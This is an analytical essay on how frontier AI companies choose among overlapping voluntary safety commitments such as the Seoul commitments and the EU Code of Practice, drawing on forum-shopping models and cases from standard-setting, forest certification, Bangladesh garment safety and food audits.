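# Selective Commitment and Forum Shopping by Frontier AI Developers

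## The voluntary commitments open to AI developers

Companies that build the most capable AI models face few laws written specifically for them. Since 2023, governments, summits and industry bodies have instead asked them to make voluntary commitments, such as testing models for dangerous abilities, protecting trained models from theft, and publishing how they deal with severe risks. By late 2026 there were at least eight overlapping sets of these commitments, from different hosts. Each company chooses which to sign, if any, and outsiders can see its choices. A company may also cite one set it has signed when asked to sign another.

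A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. The commitments define the frontier differently. The 2023 commitments covered models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", as Ee and O'Brien noted in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, so they excluded models already on sale that summer. A 2024 text covers models that match or exceed the most advanced ones. EU law presumes that a model belongs to the top class if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, a count of the arithmetic involved.

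A forum is a body or process that hosts a commitment, such as a summit, government office, standards body or industry association. Selective commitment means accepting some of the available commitments, or some parts of one, and declining the rest, whatever the motive. Forum shopping is narrower because it depends on the motive. A company shops when it chooses a forum because it expects that forum to require less, or judge more leniently, than the alternatives.

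The term "forum shopping" comes from litigation. FindLaw's *Forum Shopping*, an entry from a Merriam-Webster law dictionary, defines it as choosing the court most likely to give a favourable outcome from those that could properly hear a case. According to *The Culture of Forum Shopping in the United States* (Dodson, 2025), American rules permit and even encourage this, and litigants can choose between federal and state courts, between states, and sometimes between individual judges. In Waco, Texas, a single judge heard every patent case filed in the town, and by 2022 he had attracted almost a quarter of all US patent suits. The court then began to assign these cases at random among twelve judges. Lawyers disagree about whether forum shopping is wrong, since every plaintiff must file somewhere and will naturally prefer a court likely to favour them.

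The comparison with courts is imperfect because a plaintiff normally takes a given case to one court, whereas a developer can sign every commitment open to it, or none. Signing a weak commitment therefore doesn't show that a developer passed over a strong one, which could only be established by looking at both what it signed and what it refused to sign.

Finally, deflection means citing one commitment as a reason to be excused from another. For example, a company might tell a legislature that a bill is unnecessary because the company has already signed a pledge on the same subject.

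### The forums in date order

- White House commitments, July 2023. The Biden administration announced on 21 July that seven companies had accepted a set of promises on safety, security and trust. Five days later four of the seven launched an industry association of their own, the Frontier Model Forum.
- G7 Hiroshima code of conduct, October 2023. The leaders of the G7, a group of seven large industrial democracies, issued this code for developers of advanced AI under Japan's presidency. Companies take part by filing reports with the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, so "signing" is a loose word here.
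- Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments, May 2024. The British and South Korean governments announced these on 21 May. The text, which a policy archive reproduces as AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), has each signatory publish a safety framework, meaning its own document on how it will assess and limit severe risks from its models.
- US government testing agreements, from August 2024. The US AI Safety Institute, a federal office, first agreed with OpenAI and Anthropic that it could examine their models before release. A voluntary framework for federal review followed from an executive order of 2 June 2026, and ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) shows that advocacy groups were still asking the president to publish it in September.
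- Chinese AI safety commitments, December 2024. The host is the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, a Chinese association set up under government guidance.
- EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, July 2025. Thirteen independent experts appointed by the AI Office, a part of the European Commission, led the drafting. The finished code has separate chapters on transparency, on copyright, and on safety and security.
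- New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, February 2026. The Indian government announced them at its AI summit. Companies promised to publish aggregated data on how people use their systems and to test those systems better in under-represented languages, as Nolan (2026), in *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*, reported. The New Delhi Declaration is a separate document, which states endorsed.
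- White House Accord on Super Intelligence, September 2026. President Trump and the heads of six companies signed it on 29 September. It sets out four layers of control, running from a company's own monitoring up to a committee of its board, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

### What a signature does in law

Voluntary commitments often have no means of enforcement. The Seoul text describes its commitments as voluntary and provides neither a penalty nor a body to hear complaints. Mascellino reported that the Accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but no court will enforce it as it stands.

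A voluntary public promise can still expose a company to liability under general law. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission may act against deceptive business practices, and it has done so against firms that falsely claimed to take part in Safe Harbor, a voluntary privacy scheme. Securities law likewise forbids misleading investors on matters important to them. It is uncertain how far either body of law applies to AI safety pledges. Courts tend to dismiss vague aspirations as sales talk, and a promise about the future is usually deceptive only if the company did not intend to keep it when making it, or later falsely claims to have kept it. Much depends on the wording. Anyone can check whether Seoul's signatories published a framework by the next summit, as they undertook to do, but their undertaking "to prioritize research on societal risks" is probably too vague to support a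 lawsuit.

Unlike both other cases, the EU code is backed by a statute. The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, requires any company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market to keep technical documentation, inform the businesses that build on the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. For models with what the Act calls systemic risk, essentially the most capable ones, artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* also requires companies to evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and secure the model against attack. These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, whether or not a company has signed the code, although models already on the market by then have until August 2027. According to the European Commission, the code gives companies an accepted way to show that they meet their existing obligations and adds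 no new ones.

Refusing the code therefore does not remove the duty. The European Commission's *Article 53* requires a provider outside an approved code to "demonstrate alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission then assesses. Recital 117 in the Act's preamble, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, allows for providers who "choose not to rely" on a code.

For signers, the Commission concentrates on whether they follow the code, and it promised to treat incomplete implementation in the first year as good faith. Non-signers have to report their measures and explain why they suffice, for instance by comparing them one by one with the code's measures. The European Commission warns that non-signers may also receive more requests for information and model access, because the AI Office knows less about what they are doing. The Commission has been able to impose fines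 since 2 August 2026. The European Commission's *Article 101* sets these at up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover, and ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models* shows that the Commission must take commitments made in a code into account when it sets the amount.

Even so, signing the code does not amount to compliance. Under the Commission's guidelines, signers do not get a "presumption of conformity with the AI Act", the trade publication PYMNTS reported. A company would get that presumption only by following a European harmonised standard, a formal technical norm, and only for the duties the standard covers. A company can also sign part of the code, but it then gets only some of the benefit. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, signed only the safety and security chapter, so it has to show by other means that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright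 duties, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Any signatory may withdraw at any time.

These differences affect how much a refusal can show about a developer's motives. A developer that declines the Seoul commitments is free to do as it likes unless a law covers the same ground, whereas one that declines the EU code, as Meta did, remains under the AI Act and faces more paperwork and probably more inspection. Declining the code would be a strange way to seek leniency unless the company expects the Commission to accept less than the code requires, or doubts that it will enforce the Act strictly. The refusal is equally consistent with a belief that the code asks for more than the Act does, or with existing procedures that would be hard to rebuild around the code's chapters. Signing the EU code also deserves somewhat less credit, because signatories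 get lighter supervision and may have signed for that reason alone.

### Three questions and the evidence that bears on them

The public record can provide evidence for or against the claims that developers choose the weakest forum, take only the convenient parts of a commitment, or use one forum against another, but it rarely settles whether these claims are true.

One text is weaker than another if it demands no more on any item compared and less on at least one. If each is stricter on some item, the two can't be ranked. Many pairs of AI commitments can't be ranked because they cover different subjects. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, an organisation concerned with large-scale risks from AI, complained to Nolan that the official outcome in New Delhi left out dangers from child safety to loss of control. That may be a fair criticism of the summit, but a developer that signed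 in Seoul and then in New Delhi gave up nothing by adding a promise on a different subject. Better evidence of forum shopping would be a developer that more than once signed the weaker of two texts on the same subject and declined the stricter, when both were open to it at about the same time. Signing both, or only the stricter, would be evidence against forum shopping. If a company was never invited to sign a text, its absence isn't evidence either way, and OpenAI's absence from a Chinese industry association's list shows little.

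A company can accept a commitment only in part by leaving a chapter unsigned, defining a key term so that little falls under it, or dropping a promise when it revises its safety framework. It is easier to spot the missing part than to tell whether the company left it out because it was inconvenient. That explanation is more likely if companies regularly drop the items that are expensive or that an outsider could check, and put nothing equivalent in their place. It is less likely if the item never applied to the company (the EU's safety chapter concerns only a small number of providers) or if the company does the same thing under another name.

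Some selection happens before anyone signs, and a list of signatories won't show it, because developers don't have to decline a clause that was left out of the final text. The White House commitments of 2023, for example, gave no details on how a company should decide whether to let the public download a model. Ee and O'Brien observed that the seven companies differed substantially on this question.

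Deflection is easier to detect because it requires a company to say something. The evidence would be a letter, consultation response or testimony in which a developer cites one commitment as its reason for rejecting another or opposing a law. If a company that has signed voluntary commitments also supports binding rules, that would be evidence against deflection. Citing an existing commitment can also be legitimate. If two texts require the same report, pointing to the one already filed saves work and deprives the public of nothing. It is therefore necessary to check whether the cited commitment covers what the other commitment or law requires.

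A voluntary commitment's wording will not settle whether it leads to regulation or deflects it. In 2023, Ee and O'Brien left open whether the White House promises would be "a building block for or a blocker to regulation". The same doubt applies to the 2026 Accord, whose text allows that lawmakers may eventually turn its measures into law. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called the Accord only "a start", while the president's adviser David Sacks, in Basu's reading, treated it as all that was needed (Basu 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Sacks does not speak for a developer, so his remark is not an example of a developer deflecting regulation, but it shows how easily one could argue that the Accord is enough.

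Even if developers had signed all the soft texts and refused all the hard ones, their motive would be unclear. Worry about liability for precise promises would produce that pattern, as would pressure from a home government or a sincere view that the harder texts were badly drafted. Researchers who study courts have thousands of cases and can see filings move towards a judge whose habits suit one side. AI has about eight forums and perhaps a dozen frontier developers, too few for that kind of inference. The remaining test is whether the reasons companies give at the time fit their later conduct. A developer that objects only to a copyright chapter should have no trouble signing the one on safety, and one that calls its own methods as strict as the code's can publish them for comparison. If a developer gives a different reason for each refusal, its reasons are less credible.

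## Why a company would prefer one forum to another

Companies prefer forums with lighter requirements, but most also want an endorsement that will convince others, and one that anyone can get is unconvincing. The economists Josh Lerner and Jean Tirole modelled this conflict in a working paper they circulated in 2004. *A Model of Forum Shopping, with Special Reference to Standard Setting Organizations* (Lerner and Tirole, 2006) focuses mainly on technology firms that want an industry to adopt their invention. Such a firm first seeks approval from a standard-setting organisation, a private body that vets technical proposals. The model also covers authors who submit work to journals and firms that issue securities.

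### A model of the choice

Lerner and Tirole call the company with something to promote the sponsor, and the body that judges it the certifier. Certifiers differ in how much they care about the sponsor's profit compared with users' interests. The sponsor first picks a certifier, which studies the proposal and approves it, refuses it, or asks for changes to its price or features. Users then decide whether to adopt it.

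Chiao, Lerner and Tirole (2006), in *The Rules of Standard Setting Organizations*, give the simplest form of the model. A user who adopts the product gains *a* + *b* + *c*. The first term, *a*, is how attractive the product looks beforehand, which everybody knows. The second, *b*, is its hidden quality, which the certifier finds out but neither the users nor the sponsor know. The third, *c*, is the value to users of any concession the sponsor makes, such as free licences for its patents. Concessions reduce the sponsor's profit. Users adopt if they expect a total gain of at least zero, which is what they would get from a rival product or from carrying on as before.

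A tough certifier refuses more often, which hurts the sponsor, but users can infer from its approval that *b* is probably high. To see how the sponsor balances the two, suppose that *b* is equally likely to fall anywhere between −1 and 1, and that a certifier approves every product whose *b* reaches a pass mark *t*. Approved products then have an average *b* of (1 + *t*)/2, and users adopt if *a* + *c* + (1 + *t*)/2 is at least zero.

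Suppose a sponsor's product looks poor, with *a* = −0.6, and the sponsor offers no concession. Without a certifier, users expect −0.6 and decline. With a pass mark of 0, approved products would average 0.5, so users would still expect −0.1 and decline. With a pass mark of 0.2, the average rises to 0.6, so users just break even and adopt. The sponsor has a 0.4 chance of clearing that mark. A tougher certifier would reduce that chance and gain the sponsor nothing, since users already adopt. A sponsor whose product looks better, with *a* = −0.3, can persuade users with a far lower pass mark.

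| Sponsor | *a* | *c* | Lowest pass mark that persuades users | Chance of approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product looks poor, no concession | −0.6 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Product looks better, no concession | −0.3 | 0 | −0.4 | 0.7 |
| Product looks poor, small concession | −0.6 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.5 |

The concession in the last row raises the chance of approval from 0.4 to 0.5, so it is worth making if it costs the sponsor less than a fifth of its profit. The same concession would raise the better-looking product's chance from 0.7 to 0.8, so it would be worth making only if it cost less than an eighth. Sponsors with weak products therefore have more reason to concede.

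The pass mark is a simplification. In the paper, each certifier gives the sponsor's profit a weight, α, and approves if *a* + *b* + *c* plus α times that profit is at least zero. If the profit is 1 and there is no concession, the pass mark of 0.2 corresponds to α = 0.4, and the pass mark of −0.4 corresponds to α = 0.7, a much friendlier certifier.

In Lerner and Tirole's model, a sponsor whom users already trust goes to a friendlier certifier and concedes less, while a distrusted sponsor has to seek out a strict certifier. This is the opposite of the usual suspicion that the company with the most to hide picks the most lenient forum. The friendly certifier doesn't fool users, because they know how friendly it is and discount its approval accordingly. Lerner and Tirole also found that regulation can't improve on private choices when a proposal is mildly attractive, and that partial regulation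 makes matters worse when the proposal is attractive.

The analysis depends heavily on the assumption that the sponsor doesn't know its own hidden quality. If it did, its choice of certifier would be a clue to that quality.

### What standard-setting organisations show

Chiao and colleagues tested the model on 59 standard-setting organisations, nearly all in electronics, telecommunications and information technology. They started with a list by the legal scholar Mark Lemley, followed references to other lists, and scored each body's rules as of October 2002. A body got a point for sponsor-friendliness if it was a special-interest group (often a small, invitation-only club), if only corporations could join, if it approved standards by simple majority, and if it dated from after 1995, because observers thought newer bodies tended to favour sponsors. A separate score for concessions covered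 whether members had to license essential patents, either free or on "reasonable and non-discriminatory" terms, and whether they had to bring disputes before a panel of the organisation.

The two scores had a correlation of −0.53, so bodies that were friendlier to sponsors tended to demand less. Bodies that required free licences averaged 0.6 points for sponsor-friendliness, against 1.6 for the others. Bodies that required binding dispute resolution averaged 0.4, also against 1.6 for the others. Bodies also tended to be friendlier in fields with mature standards, and Chiao and colleagues treated maturity as a rough sign that a technology was attractive to users.

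These results fit the model but fall short of confirming it. Only 9% of the bodies had a royalty-free rule and only 9% had a way of resolving disputes, so each comparison is between a handful of organisations and all the rest. The sample also omits organisations that had already failed. More seriously, the data describe forums' rules but don't show which forums companies chose. Bodies that sponsors control might simply write rules that sponsors like, which would produce the same negative correlation even if the model's reasoning played no part.

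One further result from Chiao and colleagues is harder to explain that way: the link between friendliness and low demands could weaken or even reverse where there are few forums. A friendly certifier approves readily, so it may have to insist on large concessions before users will accept the weak proposals it attracts. A strict one may have to ask for little to attract sponsors with strong products. The researchers divided their sample at the median, between 13 and 14 other organisations in the same technical field, and found that the link was clearly tighter in the crowded half. There are about eight forums for AI commitments in total, and fewer on any one subject, so a friendly host need not have a weak text.

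Strictly worded rules can also be weak in practice. Rambus, a chip designer, sat on a standards committee whose rules required members to disclose relevant patents. It withheld a crucial filing and discussed its plan to do so in internal emails. An appeals court nevertheless ruled in 2003 that the duty to disclose was too narrow to cover that filing. Chiao and colleagues acknowledged that they could observe formal policies but not how enforceable they were.

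### When nobody hears about the refusals

A company that fails with one certifier can often try another, and outsiders may never learn of the first attempt. *Fear of Rejection?* (Farhi, Lerner and Tirole, 2013) extended the theory to this case. Academic journals don't publish lists of the papers they reject. Credit-rating agencies have kept unwelcome ratings private in return for a "break-up fee" from the companies that requested them.

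In their model, a seller can start with a demanding certifier and move to an easier one if refused, or go straight to the easier one. As more sellers try the demanding certifier first, the easier one's approval loses value, which gives the remaining sellers a reason to try the demanding one first too. Suppose that half of all acceptable products are excellent and that buyers never learn of rejections. If every seller goes straight to the easier certifier, buyers will think a product it approves has a one-in-two chance of being excellent. If half the sellers start with the demanding certifier, the chance falls to one in three, because the easier one receives only the rejects from that half. If all sellers start with the demanding certifier, the chance falls to zero.

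Farhi and colleagues give three reasons why certifiers keep quiet about rejections. Sellers favour certifiers that spare them the stigma of a public rejection. A demanding certifier with market power gains from secrecy, because hidden rejections make approval by its lower-ranked rivals look worse. And publishing rejections wouldn't help a certifier sort better sellers from worse ones. In a 2008 version of the paper, they added that demanding certifiers would not agree to disclose rejections, because doing so would make them less attractive as a group.

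In the model, compulsory disclosure helps sellers and has an ambiguous effect on buyers. Where it changes behaviour at all, it deters sellers from applying to the demanding certifier. They go straight to the easy one, and buyers lose the information that the harder test would have given them. Farhi and colleagues conceded that the case for disclosure is stronger if buyers are naive and take every approval at face value.

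The 2008 version also drops the assumption that sellers know nothing about the quality of their products. Sellers who know that their product is excellent apply to the demanding certifier, and those who know that it is mediocre apply to the lenient one. Choosing the lenient certifier therefore suggests that the product is mediocre. This seems closer to the position of an AI developer, which has usually tested its models and seen its security arrangements, though it may be as uncertain as anyone about dangers that its tests do not cover.

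### Governments that choose between institutions

Political scientists have studied the same kind of choice by governments, which care less than companies about persuading customers and more about controlling the rules. *The Regime Complex for Plant Genetic Resources* (Raustiala and Victor, 2004) introduced the term "regime complex" for a set of institutions that partly overlap on one subject, with none ranking above the others. The commitments open to AI developers fit this description fairly well, except that the EU code rests on a statute.

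They studied the ownership of seeds and plant genes. In 1983 developing countries used the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, which they dominated, to declare all such material the common heritage of mankind. The United States preferred the trade negotiations that led to the World Trade Organization (WTO), where it could link stronger patent rules to access to its market. Developing countries then added their own demands about patents to the UN's 1992 biodiversity convention. Broadly the same states belonged to both bodies, but environment ministries dealt with the convention and trade ministries with the WTO, and the rules diverged.

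Raustiala and Victor also noticed that governments sometimes deliberately wrote a rule in one institution that contradicted a rule elsewhere, to force a renegotiation. They called this strategic inconsistency. They also saw negotiators argue over "savings clauses", provisions meant to protect one agreement from the requirements of a later one. Negotiators often settled for broad language that each side could read in its own way and left the real decisions to those who would carry out the agreement.

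Alter and Meunier (2009), in *The Politics of International Regime Complexity*, distinguished forum shopping, which aims at a favourable decision on a particular problem, from regime shifting, which aims to change the wider rules. In one of their examples, governments chose election monitors that they expected to give a favourable verdict, which resembles the sponsor's choice of certifier in Lerner and Tirole. In another, developing countries that had suffered setbacks at the WTO obtained statements about public health from the World Health Organization, then cited them at the WTO to win exceptions to its patent rules. Governments as well as companies therefore cite one forum's text in another, and the practice does not always reduce protection for the public.

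Marc Busch, who studied trade disputes, argued in 2007 that a government choosing between tribunals also thinks about precedent. It may avoid the tribunal most likely to favour it today if the ruling could help others bring cases against it later. A developer might similarly avoid a promise that looks easy to keep if a legislature could copy it into law.

Scholars disagree about who gains from forum shopping. Daniel Drezner, in the same collection as Alter and Meunier's essay, argued that complexity may well favour the powerful. That is plausible for AI, since large companies can afford staff to follow every process. However, the other contributors found cases in which campaign groups and weaker states gained from having an alternative forum. Parties can also shop for stricter rules. According to *Forum Shopping in the Global Intellectual Property Rights Regime*, countries that import intellectual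 property prefer forums with weak court-like enforcement, while exporters prefer forums where it is strong. The same party may want high standards for patents on pharmaceuticals and lower ones for the use of traditional medicine.

### How overlap can raise standards

The timber trade is the main case against the idea that rival forums lower each other's standards. Overdevest and Zeitlin (2012), in *Assembling an Experimentalist Regime*, studied what happened after governments failed to agree on a binding forest treaty in 1992. Environmental groups and businesses founded a certification scheme for well-managed forests, and industry associations set up weaker rivals.

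Campaigners published detailed comparisons of the rival schemes, hoping that buyers would reject the weaker ones. Retailers and government purchasing offices had reputations to protect and began to ask whether the schemes were equivalent. The industry schemes responded by tightening their rules, adding independent audits, consultation and regular revision of their standards. The original scheme also made certification cheaper for small forest owners. Overdevest and Zeitlin concluded that without public comparison the competition "could easily have degenerated into a race to the bottom".

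Public authorities then built on the private schemes. The EU negotiated agreements with timber-exporting countries, each with a shared definition of legal timber and a licensing system, and six countries had signed by the time Overdevest and Zeitlin wrote. In 2010 the EU required every business that places wood on the European market to take care that the wood is legal. Certificates from private schemes can count towards this, but only after an assessment of each scheme's standards, monitoring and verification, which makes it harder for a firm to rely on a weak scheme.

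The argument has limits. Overdevest and Zeitlin acknowledged that the comparisons were mostly of written standards, which give little evidence of what happened in the forests. Much of the wider system was still a forecast in 2012. Other researchers found that real differences between the schemes persisted, though Overdevest and Zeitlin replied that a more prescriptive rule isn't always more effective. The mechanism also needed campaigners with the time to read the rules and customers able to buy their wood elsewhere. AI has groups that compare companies' safety policies, but it is less clear that many customers choose a model on that basis.

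### Where AI commitments depart from the model

A host usually announces an AI pledge and companies sign it without anyone first inspecting their models or security. In the numerical example this amounts to a pass mark of −1, at which everyone passes and users learn nothing about hidden quality from approval. The sponsor with *a* = −0.6 would then need a concession worth 0.6 to win users over, and users would have to believe the sponsor would keep its word. A pledge therefore resembles a concession more than a certificate. The US government's testing agreements are an exception because officials do examine models. The EU code is a partial exception because supervision follows the signature. Even without an examination, a signature might carry information if the promise would burden a careless developer more than a careful one, but that requires a precise promise and some chance that a breach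 would be discovered.

In Lerner and Tirole's model, the sponsor also picks a single certifier, as a plaintiff picks a court. A developer can sign both strict and lenient texts, which makes the sorting by reputation that the model predicts less clear.

Companies that belong to a forum can also change how friendly it is by helping to write its texts, whereas the model treats each certifier's friendliness as fixed. In 1993 the European Telecommunications Standards Institute proposed automatic licensing of any essential patent that a participant failed to disclose within 180 days, but it dropped the proposal in 1995 under pressure from information technology firms. A developer that can soften a draft has less need to look for another forum, and readers will need the earlier drafts to see what it changed.

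Finally, users in the model can refuse the product. An AI developer's customers can too, but the audience for its pledges also includes legislators and members of the public who may bear the risks of an AI system they never chose to use. A developer that mainly wants to persuade a legislature to wait needs only enough credibility to do that.

### Predictions for the AI evidence

If Lerner and Tirole's reasoning carries over, developers with the best reputations for safety should be content with lenient forums, while distrusted developers should accept stricter texts or offer extra concessions. If developers know their own weaknesses and expect scrutiny, the pattern should reverse, and the most careful developers should sign the strictest texts. A fair test needs to use developers' reputations from before they signed, because signing can improve a reputation.

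If developers only wanted to avoid compliance costs, they would choose the weaker of two comparable texts, regardless of either text's reputation. They would also join forums that require only a promise more readily than forums that examine their models. Signing both kinds of text would be evidence against this explanation, but weaker evidence if the developers had already softened the stricter text during drafting.

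The work on overlapping institutions suggests that the forums' texts will be vaguest where companies and governments disagree most. It also suggests that a developer's preferences will vary by subject, so it might accept strict rules on security but resist them on copyright. Developers should also be expected to cite one forum's text in another when the cited text is less strict. If a developer regularly cited the stricter text, that would be evidence against deflection.

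If the timber mechanism works for AI, weaker texts and company policies should become stricter after outsiders publish comparisons, especially where a large customer or a government makes its purchases conditional on the results. Without such a condition, comparisons should have little effect, and a company may even use a rival's weaker policy as a reason to relax its own.

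## How firms chose between rival standards and auditors in forestry, clothing and food

Companies in forestry, clothing and food have long had choices like those now open to AI developers, and researchers have studied how they chose. Some companies chose between rival standards, while others had already settled on a standard and chose who would audit them. The evidence of harm is stronger for the choice of auditor, which customers rarely notice.

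### Rival forest certificates

The Forest Stewardship Council (FSC), which dates from 1993, is the original scheme in Overdevest and Zeitlin's account of the timber trade. Its members vote in three chambers, which represent environmental, social and economic interests. Each chamber has a third of the votes, so the timber industry can't outvote everyone else.

The American Forest & Paper Association, a US trade body, created the Sustainable Forestry Initiative (SFI) as a rival to the Forest Stewardship Council (FSC). SFI later became independent. In 1999, European forest owners' organisations set up what is now the Programme for the Endorsement of Forest Certification (PEFC), which endorses national schemes, including SFI. *A Multi-Level Approach for Assessing the Trends and Impacts of Forest Certification* (Kadam, 2022) put the certified area at 228 million hectares for FSC and 152 million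 for SFI.

*Do Private Regulations Ratchet Up?* (Judge-Lord, Cashore and McDermott, 2020) compared FSC's American rules with SFI's on 48 social and environmental issues. The two schemes covered much the same subjects, but SFI set mandatory thresholds less often, and some of the differences were large.

| Issue | FSC rules for the US | SFI rules |
|---|---|---|
| Indigenous peoples | Free, prior and informed consent on public and private land | A written policy acknowledging a commitment to respect their rights |
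| Turning forest into something else | Forbidden, except in limited areas with clear long-term conservation benefits | No specific policy |
| Public consultation | Compulsory on public and private land | Compulsory on public land |
| Endangered species | Survey for vulnerable species or assume they are present | Protect them at known sites |

SFI was clearly less demanding for timber companies on the issues in the table, but it was more prescriptive on some others. Neither text is therefore stricter overall under the definition used here.

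### Who chose which certificate

Cashore, Vertinsky and colleagues (2005), in *Private or Self-Regulation?*, surveyed forest firms in Canada, the United States and Germany. Market access was an important reason for firms to get certified, but it wasn't enough to make them choose FSC. Those that preferred FSC thought it brought environmental benefits, while those that chose another scheme did so for economic reasons. Firms also became less likely to pursue FSC as they learned more about the alternatives. This is what we would expect if firms were shopping for lighter rules, but the rival schemes may also have suited their forests better.

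JD Irving, a family-owned Canadian firm that managed over 2 million hectares of woodland, had drawn heavy criticism for its forestry. It backed FSC when most large competitors hesitated or supported the industry's schemes. In *Company Choices on Sustainable Forestry Forest Certification*, Lawson and Cashore (2003) concluded that Irving did so partly because it wanted to answer its critics with the standard that most environmental groups supported, and to stand out from its competitors. Lerner and Tirole's model of certification predicts this behaviour from a distrusted company.

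Irving later withdrew its support for FSC in Canada's Maritime provinces but kept it in the north-eastern United States, where the forests and ownership patterns were similar. Lawson and Cashore traced the difference to the groups that wrote FSC's regional rules. In the American region, companies and environmentalists had already worked together, and they agreed early on how to make decisions. In the Maritimes, campaigners who felt that governments had shut them out of forest policy for decades used the FSC process to press their case. The two regions ended up with very different standards, and Irving felt excluded from the Canadian process. The list of certificates alone would not show why Irving withdrew. The company may have been partly escaping strict rules, since it was never willing to give up clearcutting or pesticides, but it had accepted FSC's rules across the border.

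Forest ownership also affects the choice of standard. Depoorter and Marx (2022), in *Seeing the trees for the forest*, report that PEFC certifies 30% of forests in France and FSC 0.2%, while in Austria the figures are 83% and 0.01%. They attribute the gap mainly to the small private owners who hold three-quarters of the forest in those countries and tend to favour PEFC.

South Korea is a clearer case of switching. Six of the eight forest managers with FSC certificates dropped out in 2018 and 2019, and the FSC-certified area fell from almost 400,000 hectares to about 36,000. Most of the six were public agencies, and they moved their forests to PEFC, which certified 450,000 hectares in 2019. Depoorter and Marx suggested lower costs, easier requirements or successful lobbying by PEFC as possible reasons, but had no evidence to show which of these applied.

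In other countries, owners took both certificates instead of avoiding the stricter scheme. About 70% of Chile's FSC-certified forest is also certified by PEFC, as is most of Finland's.

### Whether the forest rules rose or fell

Judge-Lord and colleagues found that both American schemes became more prescriptive between 2008 and 2016, but FSC did so faster, so there was neither a race to the bottom nor convergence. FSC's new requirements were also more likely to cost firms money, whereas many of SFI's may have benefited them, so merely counting requirements would give SFI too much credit.

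Both schemes had also made concessions in the early years. According to Lawson and Cashore, FSC made some of its principles more acceptable to the industry, and SFI gave up some of its control over policy.

A strict scheme can lose the firms it most needs to bind. In 2014 FSC changed its standard to require certified forests to keep at least 80% of their intact forest landscape, meaning large areas still in their natural state. In *Three essays on the economics of voluntary certification*, Isman (2024) and co-authors compared logging concessions that contained such forest with concessions that had none. In Russia, the concessions with intact forest became less likely to obtain or keep an FSC certificate. The rule seemed to help conserve intact forest in the concessions that stayed, but the researchers found no fall in tree loss that would explain this. Tighter rules don't always drive firms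 away. Depoorter and Marx found no decline in FSC's certified American area from 2008 to 2016, although its rules there were becoming stricter.

Firms can also stay in a scheme and ask for easier rules. *Effects of stakeholder input on voluntary sustainability standards* (Van der Ven, 2022) examined 7,945 public comments on drafts of eight standards, covering products from farmed trout to jewellery. About 92% of the comments led to no visible change. Industry sent two-thirds of the comments that carried a name, but its comments succeeded no more often than anyone else's. Standard-setters received more requests for weaker rules than for stronger ones, and were more likely to accept them. One likely reason is that an easier standard attracts more companies. Van der Ven could not observe private lobbying, which may well have shaped the drafts before the public saw them.

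### The Accord and the Alliance in Bangladesh

On 24 April 2013 Rana Plaza, a building near Dhaka that housed several garment factories, collapsed and killed more than 1,100 people. Within three months, clothing companies that bought from Bangladesh could join either of two five-year safety programmes. In May, two global union federations, IndustriALL and UNI, signed the Accord on Fire and Building Safety with a group of brands. More than 200 companies eventually signed it, most of them European, including H&M, Inditex and Primark. In July, North American companies including Walmart and Gap launched the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety, which never had more than about thirty members.

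Inspectors in both programmes applied much the same building and fire standards. The programmes differed mainly in who could enforce a company's commitments. Unions held half the seats on the Accord's steering committee, with a neutral chair from the International Labour Organization. The unions could take a brand to binding arbitration and ask a court in its home country to enforce the result. In 2016 they began arbitration against two brands over delayed repairs, and both settled, one for more than $2 million. Alliance companies, by contrast, made their commitments to one another. They took advice from Bangladeshi labour representatives, but no union was a party to the agreement or could bring a claim under it.

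Walmart and Gap's choice comes close to the pattern that would count as evidence of forum shopping. The two programmes dealt with the same subject and were open at about the same time, and both companies joined the one that outsiders could not enforce. Gap offered to sign the Accord if the clause on disputes was changed, and Walmart objected to the Accord's provisions on governance and disputes. American retailers said they feared lawsuits at home, which was reasonable because large group claims are common in the United States. However, PVH, which owns Calvin Klein, and Abercrombie & Fitch are also American, and both signed the Accord.

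The Alliance reported that its factories had completed 93% of the required repairs when it closed at the end of 2018. The Accord, which covered about 1,600 factories, more than twice as many as the Alliance, had reported about 85% in spring 2018. These figures don't show that the Alliance's factories ended up less safe, though each programme measured its own progress and the factories differed. The figures also don't show that enforceability was unimportant. The Alliance worked alongside a stricter programme, partly in the same factories, and journalists and campaigners constantly compared the two, so it might have achieved less on its own.

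### Choosing the inspector in food and forestry

Companies that follow the same standard can often still choose who checks their compliance. The British Retail Consortium (BRC), a trade body for retailers, created a food safety standard under which manufacturers hire a certifier to audit and grade each site. In *Choosing Certifiers*, Bar and Zheng (2019) tested whether manufacturers prefer lenient certifiers. For each audit, they measured a certifier's apparent leniency by the share of its grades in the preceding months that were high.

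Manufacturers were more likely to choose certifiers that had given more high grades, were nearby, or had certified them the year before. According to *How Far is a Producer willing to go for a Certified Body?*, a summary from the AAEA, the economists' association whose journal published the study, 85% of grades in the United States between 2011 and 2015 were As, the highest available. When most grades are As, a B looks bad, so a manufacturer that fears getting one has good reason to look for a more lenient certifier.

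An earlier version of the study, *Leniency and Loyalty in the Choice of Certifiers* (Bar and Zheng, 2016), pointed out that this behaviour gives certifiers an incentive to grade leniently. *Certifier competition and audit grades* (Zheng and Bar, 2023) found that sites got lower grades the first time they sought certification. That is consistent with certification having improved their practices, so rising grades don't prove that standards fell. The main result is ambiguous in a similar way, because a certifier that gives many As may have better factories as clients.

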